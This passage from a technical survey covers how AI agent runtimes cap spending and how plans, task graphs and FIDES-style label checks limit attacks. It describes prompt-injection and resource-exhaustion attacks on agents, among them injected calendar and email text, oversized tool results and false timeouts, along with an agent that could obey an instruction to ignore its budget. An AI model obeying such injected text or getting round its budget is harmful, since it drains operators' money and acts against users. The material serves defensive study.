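An operator could also tell the agent in its instructions to stop after spending a dollar, but the model lacks the records to track its spending. The provider reports the tokens of a response only after generating it. In Anthropic's kit, a sub-agent returns only its final answer to the agent that started it, so the main agent doesn't receive the rest of the text that the sub-agent read and wrote. When the runtime replaces old history with a summary, the model also loses details of earlier calls. Even with accurate figures, the model could follow an attacker's instruction to ignore them. AWS recommends enforcing budgets outside the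 agent's loop so that manipulated text can't switch them off.

### Checking before or after a call

Many runtimes check spending only after each model response. In Anthropic's kit, a run can exceed its cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any running sub-agents spend before they stop. One response can cost a lot relative to a small cap. Ozmen, in *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, describes asking Claude Code for a 5,000-word essay with a cap of $0.05. Claude Code returned the complete essay at a cost of $0.152.

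Khan's test with a $0.02 limit included two tools that count dollars: a cost-tracking add-on for LangGraph and LiteLLM's gateway. Both exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. When the check comes after the call, almost any run that reaches the limit goes a little past it, so the number of overruns doesn't measure their size. In LiteLLM's example error message, a session with a $5 cap stopped at $5.0032.

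A runtime that must never exceed the cap has to act before the call, when the actual cost is still unknown. It can do so by setting aside the most that the call could cost, an operation known as a reservation:

1. The runtime estimates the highest possible cost, which is the price of the whole input plus the price of the longest output the call allows.
2. In a single step that no other agent can interrupt, it compares this amount with the available balance and deducts it. If the balance is too small, it refuses the call.
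3. It sends the call with the same maximum output.
4. When the response arrives, it calculates the actual cost from the reported usage and returns the difference to the balance.
5. If the call fails, it treats the whole reservation as spent.

For a call to Mistral Small 4 with 50,000 input tokens and a maximum output of 4,000 tokens, the runtime reserves 0.99 cents at the prices given earlier: 0.75 cents for the input and 0.24 cents for the output. If 45,000 of the input tokens then come from the cache and the model writes only 500 tokens, the call costs 0.17 cents and the runtime returns 0.82 cents.

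The procedure keeps spending within the cap B. It accepts a new reservation r only if S + R + r is at most B, where S is the total cost of settled calls and R is the sum of open reservations. When the call settles at an actual cost c, R falls by r and S rises by c, so S + R can't increase as long as c is no larger than r. S + R therefore never exceeds B, and neither does S.

Khan built a Rust library for this procedure. In 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness in the models' output, none exceeded its cap, and the library never refused a call it should have allowed. For an agent without sub-agents, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate worked equally well, with no overruns in 30 runs. The estimate matters more than the programming language. Another Python version used a rougher estimate, reserved too little, and ended at 168% of the cap with one provider and 153% with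 another.

### When sub-agents share a budget

Suppose a run has a $1.00 cap and has already spent $0.80. Three sub-agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees $0.20 left, enough for a $0.15 call, so all three make their calls. The run ends up spending $1.25, although each balance was correct when checked.

With a reservation, the first sub-agent's deduction leaves $0.05 available. The other two checks fail, and the run ends at $0.95. The runtime has to compare the balance and deduct the money atomically, meaning no other agent can act between the two steps. Otherwise, two sub-agents could still both pass the check before either deduction is made.

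Programmers call this kind of error a race. Many races depend on unlucky timing within a fraction of a second, but a runtime that checks the limit before a model call and records the cost afterwards leaves a gap as long as the call, which can be many seconds.

Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 0.023 cents, and the versions with reservations reserved 0.031 cents per call.

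| Accounting | Cap | Sub-agents that ran | Average spending | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter in Python, no lock | 0.06 cents | 3 of 3 | 0.069 cents | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter in Python, with lock and reservation | 0.06 cents | 1 of 3 | 0.023 cents | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split into three, in Rust | 0.06 cents | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split into three, in Rust | 0.10 cents | 3 of 3 | 0.069 cents | 0 of 30 |
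| Shared counter in Rust, with lock and reservation (shorter prompt) | 0.06 cents | 1 of 3 | 0.001 cents | 0 of 30 |

The lock makes the check and the deduction atomic. The 30 repetitions add little evidence beyond the first, because Khan set the model to give nearly the same output each time and wrote the faulty code to show the race. The experiment shows how the error works, but not how often it happens in practice. The catalogue's 11 reports about sub-agents are the evidence that it does happen.

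Staying below the cap also prevented some work. With the smaller cap, the split budget gave each sub-agent 0.02 cents, less than the reservation for one call, so none of them did any work. The shared counter let one sub-agent run and refused the other two. After the first call settled, 0.037 cents remained, enough for another reservation, so a runtime that let refused sub-agents wait and retry could have run two of the three.

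The faulty counter is also hard to find by testing. Khan tried several caps, and the counter failed only when the three calls together exceeded the cap. An operator who tests with a generous budget will see no error and may discover the fault only in production, when the balance runs low.

Khan's library instead prevents the mistake by making a budget a value that the program can't copy. When an agent passes part of its budget to a sub-agent, it gives up that part, and Rust's compiler rejects a program that tries to use it again. In Python, a program with a forgotten lock still runs and sometimes overspends. However, none of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust, and the protection covers only one process. Agents on several servers would need a shared reservation service, which Khan sketches but has not built for real use.

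Commercial runtimes deal with part of the problem. In Anthropic's kit, sub-agents' spending counts towards the main cap. Once the total reaches the cap, the kit starts no new sub-agents and stops those running in the background. Docker's shared budget also keeps agents from multiplying their allowance. Both count only spending from completed calls, so calls in progress can still take the total over the cap. LiteLLM checks the session's total before each call and adds the cost afterwards, as Khan's faulty counter does, so several simultaneous calls in one session could all pass the check.

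### What reservations cost and when they fail

A reservation has to cover the worst case, so it usually sets aside far more than the call will cost. Khan's default method estimates tokens from the length of the request in bytes and, for Anthropic's models, doubles the result. Khan says a reservation is typically four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5 times, which suggests that a minority of very large reservations raised the mean.

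The unused part of each reservation returns to the balance after the call, but reserving it can block useful work near the limit. When Khan added the library to an existing Rust framework, an agent with a cap of $0.05 completed 22 of 40 tasks for $0.0404 before the runtime refused the rest. The remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more tasks at the same average cost, but it was slightly less than the average reservation, which was 5.6 times the actual cost.

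A more accurate estimate reduces this waste. Adjusting the estimate based on earlier calls lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Having the provider count the tokens in advance lowered it to about 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, or about one and a half to three minutes over 100 calls.

The bound also fails if the provider bills for tokens that the reservation didn't include. Reasoning models generate hidden text before they answer, which Khan puts at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. According to Khan, the maximum output setting doesn't limit this text, so a call can cost more than the runtime reserved. Operators should check whether their provider's output cap includes reasoning. Providers also offer separate controls for the amount of reasoning, and Khan recommends these as the main limit for such models, along with a reservation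 for the rest of the run. For example, a reasoning cap of 1,024 tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents to the reservation for each call.

All these calculations rely on the provider's report of what each call used, and that report can be incomplete. If the runtime cancels a response halfway, the final usage figures may never arrive. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the actual cost. Of 1,000 sessions, 666 exceeded their cap, by an average of 14% across all sessions. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the actual bill after every third call reduced the average excess to 23%. Khan's library doesn't include this comparison, which requires access to billing data during the run.

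### Defaults, resets and gaps

Several runtimes don't limit spending unless the developer sets a limit. Anthropic's *Agent SDK reference* lists no default limit on turns or dollars. OpenAI's kit limited a run to ten turns by default in version 0.6.0, according to a copy of its reference by the software company Tessl, though later versions may differ. OpenAI's guide to running agents describes limits on turns and on how long a tool call can run, but no limit on tokens or money for the whole run.

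| Runtime | Main limits | Default | What starts the count again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns, time per tool call | 10 turns in version 0.6.0 | Each new run, usually the user's next message |
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns, dollars, number and depth of sub-agents | No cap on turns or dollars | For dollars, a resumed session or a command that clears the history |
| Docker Agent | Dollars, tokens, working time | No budget | A new session |
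| LiteLLM gateway | Model calls and dollars per session | Off until the operator sets them | A new session identifier, or expiry of the counter after an hour by default |
| Guild | Model calls, tokens, time per turn, optional dollar budgets | Call, token and time limits on, dollar budgets off | For calls and tokens in a chat, each message from the user |

A limit that resets with every message gives a hostile user a new allowance each time. In OpenAI's kit, a run covers one message from the user and everything the agents do in response. With a limit of ten turns per run, a conversation with 20 user messages can take up to 200 turns. Guild's limits on calls and tokens also reset with each chat message, but for automated jobs they cover the whole run, including its sub-agents. Docker deliberately counts across all messages in a session, on the grounds that users could get around a limit that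 reset with each message.

In Anthropic's kit, the dollar count continues from one message to the next, but spending from before a session was resumed doesn't count towards the new cap. A program that resumes the same session ten times, with a $1 cap each time, can spend about $10. The turn limit has a smaller gap, because if another message is waiting when a run reaches the limit, the kit starts a new turn for it and restarts the count.

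LiteLLM's counters expire after an hour by default. If the hour starts with the first call, a loop that spends $4 an hour never reaches a cap of $5. If each new call extends the hour, the loop would reach the cap, but the counter for an agent that runs once every two hours would still start from zero each time.

The figures a runtime displays can also be incomplete. One of the usage fields in Anthropic's kit leaves out sub-agents, and after a crash the final report may show all costs as zero. A company that adds up these fields would underestimate its spending. Anthropic advises using the field that covers the whole tree of agents and basing financial decisions on the actual bill.

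Guild's dollar budgets can apply to a user, an agent or a whole workspace. A session started through an API key has no identifiable user, so the user budget doesn't apply and the call goes through. Security engineers call this failing open, as opposed to failing closed, which would block the call. An agent or workspace budget can still stop the call.

Some settings only produce a warning. Guild alerts administrators when 80% of a dollar budget is spent, but allows calls until the budget runs out. When Docker can't find a price for a model, it displays a warning and continues the run. The dollar cap can't stop a run that uses only such models, though a token or time limit still can. AWS advises checking the budget before each call rather than relying on alerts after the fact. An alert would have helped Albergotti only if he had read it while travelling.

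## How far a plan can be bounded before it runs

Run limits take effect only after an agent has started using resources. If operators knew in advance the most a task could use, they could refuse it, ask the user to approve it, or set limits to fit it. How accurately they can estimate this maximum depends on how much of the run the agent decides before it reads outside data.

### Choosing each step or planning first

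The agent that fixed the failing tests chose each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares this design, known as ReAct, with plan-then-execute. In plan-then-execute, a planner writes out all the steps at the start and an executor then carries them out. The planner is usually a powerful model, while the executor can be a cheaper model or ordinary code that calls no model.

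An agent that chooses each step as it goes can react to surprises, but it can also keep repeating a failed call. A planner has to guess what the tools will return, and it uses tokens before any work begins. Del Rosario and colleagues estimate that a planning call for a complex task uses 3,000 to 4,500 tokens, which can be more than a ReAct agent needs for a whole simple task. They expect planning to make up for this on longer tasks because the powerful model runs less often. They support these claims mostly with blog posts, so the figures are only rough guides.

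Without a plan, the operator can still calculate a worst case from a step cap. *λA* (Liu, 2026) describes agents in a small formal language that caps every loop at n passes. Liu proves that such a loop ends within n passes if every model call and tool call ends. Liu also proves that the loop costs at most n times the most expensive call. With 20 steps at $0.01 per call, the maximum is $0.20.

The second theorem needs a correction. Its proof counts one call per pass, but Liu's description of a pass includes a model call followed by a tool call. The bound should be n times the sum of the most expensive model call and the most expensive tool call.

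It is also easy to enter the wrong token count per call, because calls get longer as the history grows. With a starting text of 2,000 tokens and tool results of 1,000 tokens each, 20 model calls read 230,000 tokens. Multiplying the first call's tokens by 20 gives only 40,000, while using the last call's gives 420,000, which is a safe upper bound but almost twice the true total.

### Plan shapes and their worst cases

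A plan can give a tighter figure because its steps differ in cost and the operator can add them up separately.

| Shape of the plan | Largest possible cost | What the operator must limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The sum of the largest cost of each step | The length of each input and output |
| Branches | The shared steps plus the most expensive branch | The same, for every branch |
| Loop over data | The number of items times the largest cost per item | The number and length of the items |
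| Plan that may be rewritten | The number of versions times the largest cost of one version | The number of rewrites and the length of each plan |
| Plan that starts sub-agents | The number of agents times the largest cost of one agent | The number of agents, or one budget for all of them |

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a fixed list of tool calls. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to a fixed address.

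When a plan has branches, outside data may determine which path the run takes. If one branch uses 5,000 tokens and the other 40,000, the operator has to budget for 40,000, since an attacker who controls the data may be able to choose the branch. A fallback has a higher worst case than an ordinary branch between the same tools, because under the rule "if tool A fails, try tool B", the run may use both.

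Loops over data are harder to bound because the plan doesn't contain the number of items. Suppose a plan includes the instruction "summarise each unread message", and each message uses 4,500 tokens, including the instructions and the summary. The same plan then uses 225,000 tokens on a mailbox with 50 unread messages and 22.5 million on one with 5,000. Unless the loop has a cap, anyone who can send messages to the mailbox can increase the number of tokens it uses.

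A cap of 100 messages would limit usage to 450,000 tokens, but only if handling each message takes no more than 4,500 tokens. Senders choose how long their messages are, so the operator also needs a maximum length. The calculation also assumes that the runtime handles each message in a separate context. If it kept all the earlier messages and summaries, 50 messages would use about 5.7 million tokens, 25 times as many as with separate contexts.

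Some tasks need such a loop. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a user who wants to tell all regular collaborators about a vacation. The assistant can't know at the start how many emails it will send, so the plan has to allow for a variable number.

A plan that the agent may rewrite has no maximum token use until someone limits the number of rewrites. In Del Rosario and colleagues' version, a model reviews the plan after every step and either continues or replaces it. Suppose a plan has ten steps of 5,000 tokens each, and each planning or review call uses 4,500. Following the original plan without reviews uses 54,500 tokens. With reviews and up to three replacement plans of the same length, the worst case is 384,500 tokens, about seven times as much. The real figure would be higher, since each review also reads the growing history.

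Sub-agents can make the number of passes grow even faster. Liu assumes in the proof that the loop calls itself at most once per pass. If each pass could start two copies of the loop, each with one pass fewer left, a limit of 20 would allow more than a million passes.

Even a few sub-agents can be expensive. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a news report about a research system with four agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

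A shared budget sets a bound without anyone having to predict how many agents there will be. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed runtime for agents, each agent's usage counts against its own budget and the budgets of all the agents above it. The first agent's budget therefore covers the entire tree.

### Why no general test can tell whether a program ends

A planner can also write its plan as a computer program, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call code-then-execute. A program can express almost any task, but it may contain a loop that never ends. No checker can find every such loop without also rejecting some programs that do end.

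Determining whether a program ends is the halting problem, which Alan Turing analysed in 1936. No checker can do this correctly for every program. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. The program would loop forever if the checker reported that it ends, and end if the checker reported that it loops forever, so the checker would be wrong either way.

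*SoK* (2025), a paper on trust and permissions in agent interactions, applies this result to agents. An agent loop with external memory and recursive tool calls can carry out any computation, so predicting whether the agent will take a particular sensitive action is as hard as the halting problem. The paper concludes that no one can quantify an agent's risk in advance.

The cost of a run can often still be bounded in advance. Turing proved that no single test can determine whether every program halts, but many particular programs are easy to check. An operator can also force a run to end. If a run may make at most 20 model calls of limited length, those calls have a maximum cost, even if nobody can predict what the agent will do with them.

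Approximate tests can still find mistakes. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that examines an agent's source code without running it, and applied it to 6,549 repositories. The tool looks for paths that lead back to the same resource-intensive operation, including paths that the agent framework adds, and checks whether they have an effective limit.

Liu wrote a similar checker for configuration files and classed 94.1% of 835 real configurations as incomplete, but most of these agents may well be able to stop. When the checker read only the configuration file, 54% of its warnings were correct, because many projects put part of the logic in Python code. CrewAI, for example, handles the end of a run there. When the checker also read the code, 96% to 100% of its warnings were correct in samples of up to 175 configurations.

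An operator could also ask a language model whether a plan will end. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) reports that models often predict correctly whether a C program terminates. But when they predict that it won't, they frequently fail to give a proof that verification software accepts. Their answers may be useful as warnings, but the operator still needs a run limit.

Software engineers have two established ways around the halting problem. They can restrict what a program may contain so that a checker can verify that it halts, or they can allow any program and meter it while it runs.

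Linux takes the restrictive approach with eBPF, a system that runs small programs inside the operating system's core, for example to filter network traffic. Before a program runs, a verifier follows its possible paths. Early versions of the verifier allowed no loops, but current ones accept a loop if they can establish that it ends. If the verifier has not finished after examining a million instructions, Linux does not load the program. Some of the programs rejected by these checks would have been harmless.

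Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs for its users, meters them instead. It charges for each operation in units called gas, and the user sets the most gas a transaction may use. If the gas runs out, Ethereum stops the program and undoes its changes to the shared records, but the user still pays for the gas.

Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, offers a similar meter called fuel. A program that runs out of fuel normally stops with an error, but the software running Wasmtime can instead pause the program and resume it later. Unlike Ethereum, Wasmtime doesn't undo effects outside the program, such as a file already written to disk.

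An agent runtime can use both approaches. If a plan may contain only fixed steps, branches and capped loops, ordinary software can calculate the maximum number of calls in advance. The length of each call must still be metered or capped. Khan points out that a spending cap limits the damage from overspending, whether an accident or an attack caused it. Like Wasmtime and unlike Ethereum, an agent runtime can't undo some of what a run has already done, such as sending an email.

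### What a fixed plan limits and what it leaves open

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend plan-then-execute as a defence against prompt injection. In the schedule example, a malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't add another tool call. The planner finishes before the agent reads the entry, so the number of calls is also fixed, which limits costs at no extra effort.

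Limiting the number of tool calls before a plan runs would block much of the attack by Zhou and colleagues, whose malicious server needed the agent to call it repeatedly. The attacks by Zhang and colleagues also added little to the cost when the number of tool calls was fixed, but those agents did not plan ahead, so this is only indirect evidence.

A fixed list of steps doesn't limit how long the results are. If a program asks a model to format calendar data, a huge entry makes the input longer, and an injected instruction can make the model write more. With a context limit of 200,000 tokens, that one call could use almost all of them, whereas an ordinary calendar might need 3,000. The runtime still has to limit the size of tool results and model outputs.

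Another design by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues limits outputs more tightly. To find invoices among a user's files, it gives each file to a separate model that can answer only yes or no. A malicious file can affect only its own answer, and its text never enters another file's call. But the design makes at least one call per file, so anyone who can add files can increase the number of calls.

A single step of the plan may also contain a loop, because Del Rosario and colleagues allow a ReAct agent to execute it. Outside data can't add a step to the main plan, but it can prolong the work within one. Their sample code gives each executor only the tool its step needs, but the executor can still use that tool repeatedly. The code also gives each executor the results of all earlier steps, so a long result can still increase the amount of text that later steps process.

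A stricter plan also makes an agent less capable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an assistant working with files may not be able to choose its commands in advance if each command depends on the result of the one before. A database agent that can't look at its query results can't judge whether they answer the user's question.

### A frozen task graph with one-time budgets

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues try to keep some of this flexibility by fixing only the outline of a task. They designed the system for managed services such as customer support. Before a run starts, trusted software called the host loads a graph showing which subtasks must be complete before others can begin. The graph has no cycles, and nobody can change it during the run.

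Each subtask, or node, has its own allowed tools, token budget and completion test. Inside a node, the agent can plan and replan as often as the budget allows. It can't add nodes, so it can't create new budgets by dividing the work differently.

The host checks whether a node is complete against a trusted record, such as the order database, rather than relying on the agent's report. If the node is complete, the host issues a certificate that unlocks the next nodes. The agent never sees the test, and a tool result that contains the word "completed" has no effect.

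When a node finishes, ordinary software extracts a short set of facts from its conversation by fixed rules, and the host replaces the conversation with those facts so later nodes don't have to reread everything earlier. If the necessary facts don't fit, the host rejects the transfer or treats it as an exception, so that it never silently drops a permission or an unfinished duty.

Chen and colleagues base the budgets on harmless runs. For each node, they calculate the smallest balance that would have let every call through, given that the runtime reserves, before each call, the most tokens that call could use. Suppose a node makes three calls that use 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens. The last call has 6,500 tokens of input and may produce up to 16,000 tokens of output, so the runtime must reserve 22,500 tokens for it. The node has already used 11,000 tokens, so it needs a balance of 33,500,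 although it ends up using only 18,000.

Chen and colleagues take the greatest need of any node in each training task. They set the reference at the 95th percentile of these values, correct it by testing predictions on tasks left out of the calculation, and add a 2% margin. This gives one figure for each model and type of service, which the host raises if a node's first call needs more. The bound is loose for easy work because a simple lookup can get as large a budget as a difficult node. They also say that the correction doesn't guarantee that a given share of future tasks will fit.

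The paper doesn't fully explain this calibration. Its formula needs at least 19 training tasks, but one of the five test domains has only three. The formula also assigns an infinite value to any training task the agent fails. In the banking domain, where the agents solved about half the test tasks, two such failures among the 58 training tasks would make the calibration impossible. The paper doesn't report how many training tasks failed or whether the researchers repeated the failed tasks until they succeeded.

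A node receives its budget only once, and a retry, a restart or a new name doesn't renew it. The host can try to recover a node with tokens from a separate recovery pool when the budget runs out, a tool fails temporarily, or the host detects a loop that makes no progress. To do this, the host stops ordinary work, establishes which actions have taken effect, and restarts the node with a fresh context built from verified facts.

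The recovery pool holds 10% of the run's token cap, so a run capped at 500,000 tokens would have 50,000 for recovery and 450,000 for ordinary work. All nodes share the pool and a maximum of three recovery attempts. Nothing refills the pool, because an attacker could otherwise obtain more tokens by repeatedly interrupting the agent. Separate limits cap each run at 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds.

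Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated customer-service tasks, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent had the same task graph, step limit and deadline, but no certificates, node budgets, gateway or recovery. The table gives the results for Qwen without an attack and under the strongest version of each attack.

| Condition | Average tokens without the controls | Average tokens with the controls | Effect of the controls on task success |
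|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None (76% in both cases) |
| Four additions of 128 KiB to the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | Fell from 57% to 43% |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of extra text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Fell by 3 percentage points |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | Rose from 43% to 48% |

The controls helped most against the oversized tool result, probably because the gateway calculates the size of a request before sending it and can refuse a call that exceeds a node's budget. The large rise without the controls also shows that a fixed task graph alone does little to limit the length of the text inside it.

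Recovery saved many of the interrupted tasks. Across all strengths of each attack, it raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 23% to 64% for the oversized results, from 21% to 58% for the additions to the context, and from 31% to 55% for the false timeouts. On average, recovery used 19% to 39% of the pool, depending on the attack.

The controls that saved tokens sometimes reduced the number of completed tasks. Under the strongest attack on the context, they lowered task success from 57% to 43%, a loss of about 18 of the 127 tasks. With DeepSeek, the controls cut consumption under the oversized-result attack from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000, but task success was lower under the strongest version of all three attacks. Smaller differences are less certain, since 3 percentage points is only about four tasks.

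The experiment is a weak test of endless loops, because the attack that imitates them sends at most four false errors. The attacks also had fixed contents, so they didn't adapt to the budgets or detection thresholds. The paper doesn't give the token caps for whole runs, so readers can't compare average use with the guaranteed maximum.

The guarantee holds only if the host, the gateway and the records used to verify progress are free from tampering, and every model call goes through the gateway. The model provider must also enforce the output limit and report usage correctly. If a call uses more than its reservation, the host stops the run, but the bound no longer holds. The operator also needs a task graph and a reliable completion test for every supported task.

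### Dividing a budget among delegates

Ye and Tan look at a different case, in which the main agent decides during the run what to delegate. Their agent contract has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and stopping conditions. An agent with a contract can issue smaller contracts to other agents, but their budgets can't add up to more than its own.

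It can divide the budget equally, let the delegates request amounts, or allocate shares according to the expected difficulty of the work. In the last case, with a total budget B, a reserve R and a weight w for each delegate, a delegate's share is:

(B − R) · w / (sum of all weights)

Suppose the main agent has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10,000 in reserve, and gives a researcher, an analyst and a writer weights of 4, 3 and 2. They receive 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tokens. If the researcher uses only 25,000, the other 15,000 join the reserve, and the main agent then has 25,000 tokens to give to any agent that needs more.

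The rule also limits delegation at deeper levels. If the researcher divided 40,000 tokens equally among five helpers, each would get at most 8,000. If one of those helpers then divided its share equally among five more, each would get at most 1,600. The total can't grow, but the shares may soon become too small for a single call, as happened when Khan divided a small budget among three sub-agents.

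Ye and Tan tested the method on 50 research topics with three agents that worked one after another. They report no violations of the budget rule, but this result covers only the amounts that the main agent handed out. One agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the system stopped it, because the system learned how many tokens a call used only after the call had finished. With the shares in the example above, the three agents could have used 106,000 tokens in total, although their budgets added up to 90,000. Reserving tokens before each call would prevent such overruns.

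With contracts, the variance in report quality was 26.7 times lower across all runs, but only 1.4 times lower when one failed run without contracts was excluded.

In another of the paper's experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems, and another reviewed it and could ask for changes. With a contract, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem, 90% fewer than the 34,606 they used without one. The variance was also 525 times lower. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the reduction.

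The 50,000-token budget itself probably contributed little, since it was more than 14 times what the agents with contracts used on average. These agents also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, and they received updates on their remaining budget. Ye and Tan didn't test these changes separately. The agents solved 37 problems with contracts and 42 without them, a difference that could be due to chance or to a real loss from stopping earlier.

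## Why integrity designs leave exhaustion to other controls

Token budgets and task graphs limit how much an agent consumes, but they don't check whose text led it to act. Defences against prompt injection usually check this but leave consumption unlimited. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is a good example because its rules are precise enough to trace how a run could obey them all and never end.

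### How FIDES checks an action

FIDES labels every message, tool result and stored value with whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, ordinary software combines the labels. The result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

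The model's output is harder to label, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced it. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model read. One untrusted email in the context makes every later tool call untrusted.

Before each tool call, the runtime compares the labels with a policy. A consequential call, such as a bank transfer, may run only if the request for it is trusted. A call that sends data out may run only if all the recipients are allowed to read the data. In the earlier example, a stranger's email contained an instruction for the agent to send the stranger the top message in the mailbox. The resulting call fails the integrity rule because the model requested it after reading the stranger's text.

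The same rule would block the legitimate summary, since a basic agent has to read the emails before it can summarise them. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted tool results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. A separate model without tools reads the contents and writes the summary into another variable. The planning model then asks to send the manager an email with that variable as its text. It has chosen the tool and the recipient without reading anything untrusted, so the request is trusted even though the email's text isn't.

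Some tasks require the agent to react to what it finds. For example, a user may want a calendar entry only if one of the emails contains a meeting request. The separate model can then output yes or no for the planning model to read. This output is still untrusted, but the operator's policy can allow it because one bit is unlikely to work as a prompt injection.

Costa and colleagues tested these ideas on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic GPT-4o agent. With the checks, none did, excluding cases that the researchers found the benchmark had misjudged. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who knows the rules might do better.

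AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's goal, such as sending a particular message. An attack that just made the run longer would appear in the results only if the agent failed to complete the user's task.

The formal model behind FIDES also leaves out resource use. It defines the solution of a task as a sequence of actions that ends with a final answer, and it allows any number of model queries in between, because queries don't affect whether the task is complete. By this definition, a run with 10,000 model calls solves the task just as well as a run with four. That is a sensible simplification for studying who can influence an action.

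### A run that breaks no rule

Suppose a user asks the agent to read emails about a project until the current status is clear, then send a summary to the manager. A stranger has sent emails that make the status look unsettled. The table shows the run under FIDES, assuming that the operator's policy treats reading mail as inconsequential and lets the planning model use yes-or-no answers.

| Step | Integrity | Confidentiality |
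|---|---|---|
| The agent reads some emails | Reading changes nothing, so the rule doesn't apply | Nothing leaves the mailbox |
| The separate model reports that the status isn't clear | This model has no tools | The answer stays in a variable |
| The planning model looks at the answer | The policy allows one untrusted bit | The answer stays inside the run |
| The agent reads the emails again | Reading changes nothing, so the rule doesn't apply | Nothing leaves the mailbox |

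The last three steps can repeat indefinitely, passing every check each time, so that the agent never sends the summary. One bit is enough to decide whether a loop continues, even if it may be too little to contain an instruction. This constructed example shows what the rules permit, and a real model might well stop after a few rounds.

Hiding the emails from the planning model slows the growth of the bill. With a starting text of 2,000 tokens and 100 tokens added per call, the planning model reads about 5.1 million tokens over 300 calls. If each call added a 1,000-token email instead, it would read about 45.5 million. The lower figure excludes the tokens read by the separate model, and the integrity and confidentiality rules would still let the run continue past 300 calls.

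Costa and colleagues also discuss a stricter rule, which allows a tool call only if the model based it on trusted input. This rule would end the loop when the agent tries to read the mail again, because that decision depends on an untrusted answer. Integrity rules can therefore prevent some exhaustion as a side effect.

The stricter rule would also block legitimate tasks in which the agent has to decide what to do next based on an email. It wouldn't stop an agent that loops by mistake over trusted data, because every request in that loop is trusted. Model queries pass without a check in any case because the researchers treat them as inconsequential, though they note that a runtime could check every planner decision instead.

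### Why a cap guarantees a stop but not a result

In 1977, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider turned this intuition into formal definitions in 1985. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), extend their definition of safety to runs that may stop or go on forever. Let σ be a run, written as a sequence of steps, and let P be the set of all runs that meet the requirement. P is a safety property if:

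for every σ outside P, there is a number i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by any continuation, are also outside P

A safety property is one that any violating run breaks after a finite number of steps, with no later step able to repair the violation. "At most 20 model calls" is a safety property because a run breaks it at the 21st call, and "the stranger receives no message" is one too.

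"The manager eventually receives the summary" is a liveness property. However many calls the agent has made, its next step could still be the right email, so an observer can never identify a moment when the run failed. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every requirement on individual runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, a user may want the summary to reach the manager, which is a liveness property, and to reach nobody else, which is a safety property.

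In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor sees only one run, so the policy must judge each run separately. The monitor can't see the future, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable now, even if a later step would have put things right. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet these conditions, so a monitor of this type can't enforce any other policy.

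Schneider describes the monitors as automata that change state as the program takes steps and stop the program when the current state has no move for the next step. A rule against sending messages after reading a file needs two states, one for before the read and one for after. A cap of 20 model calls needs 21 states, one for each count from zero to 20, and the last state has no move for another call. FIDES's integrity rule also depends on what the agent has read so far. A permission rule and a step cap can therefore run in the same kind of monitor.

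Neither the rule nor the cap can make the agent finish its work. One of Schneider's examples is a seller who has received a customer's payment and may now do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can block everything else the seller tries to do, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a runtime can make sure an agent uses only the mail tools and makes no more than 20 model calls, but it can't make sure the manager gets a summary.

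Making a policy stricter never breaks a safety property. A policy that allows no runs satisfies every safety property. An agent service that refused every request, for example, would never leak a document, send an unauthorised email or exceed its budget.

### Waiting times and deadlines

Availability becomes a safety property if the requirement includes a deadline, because a breach is visible as soon as the deadline passes. In 1984, the security researcher Virgil Gligor defined availability as a guarantee that no user waits for a resource longer than a maximum time.

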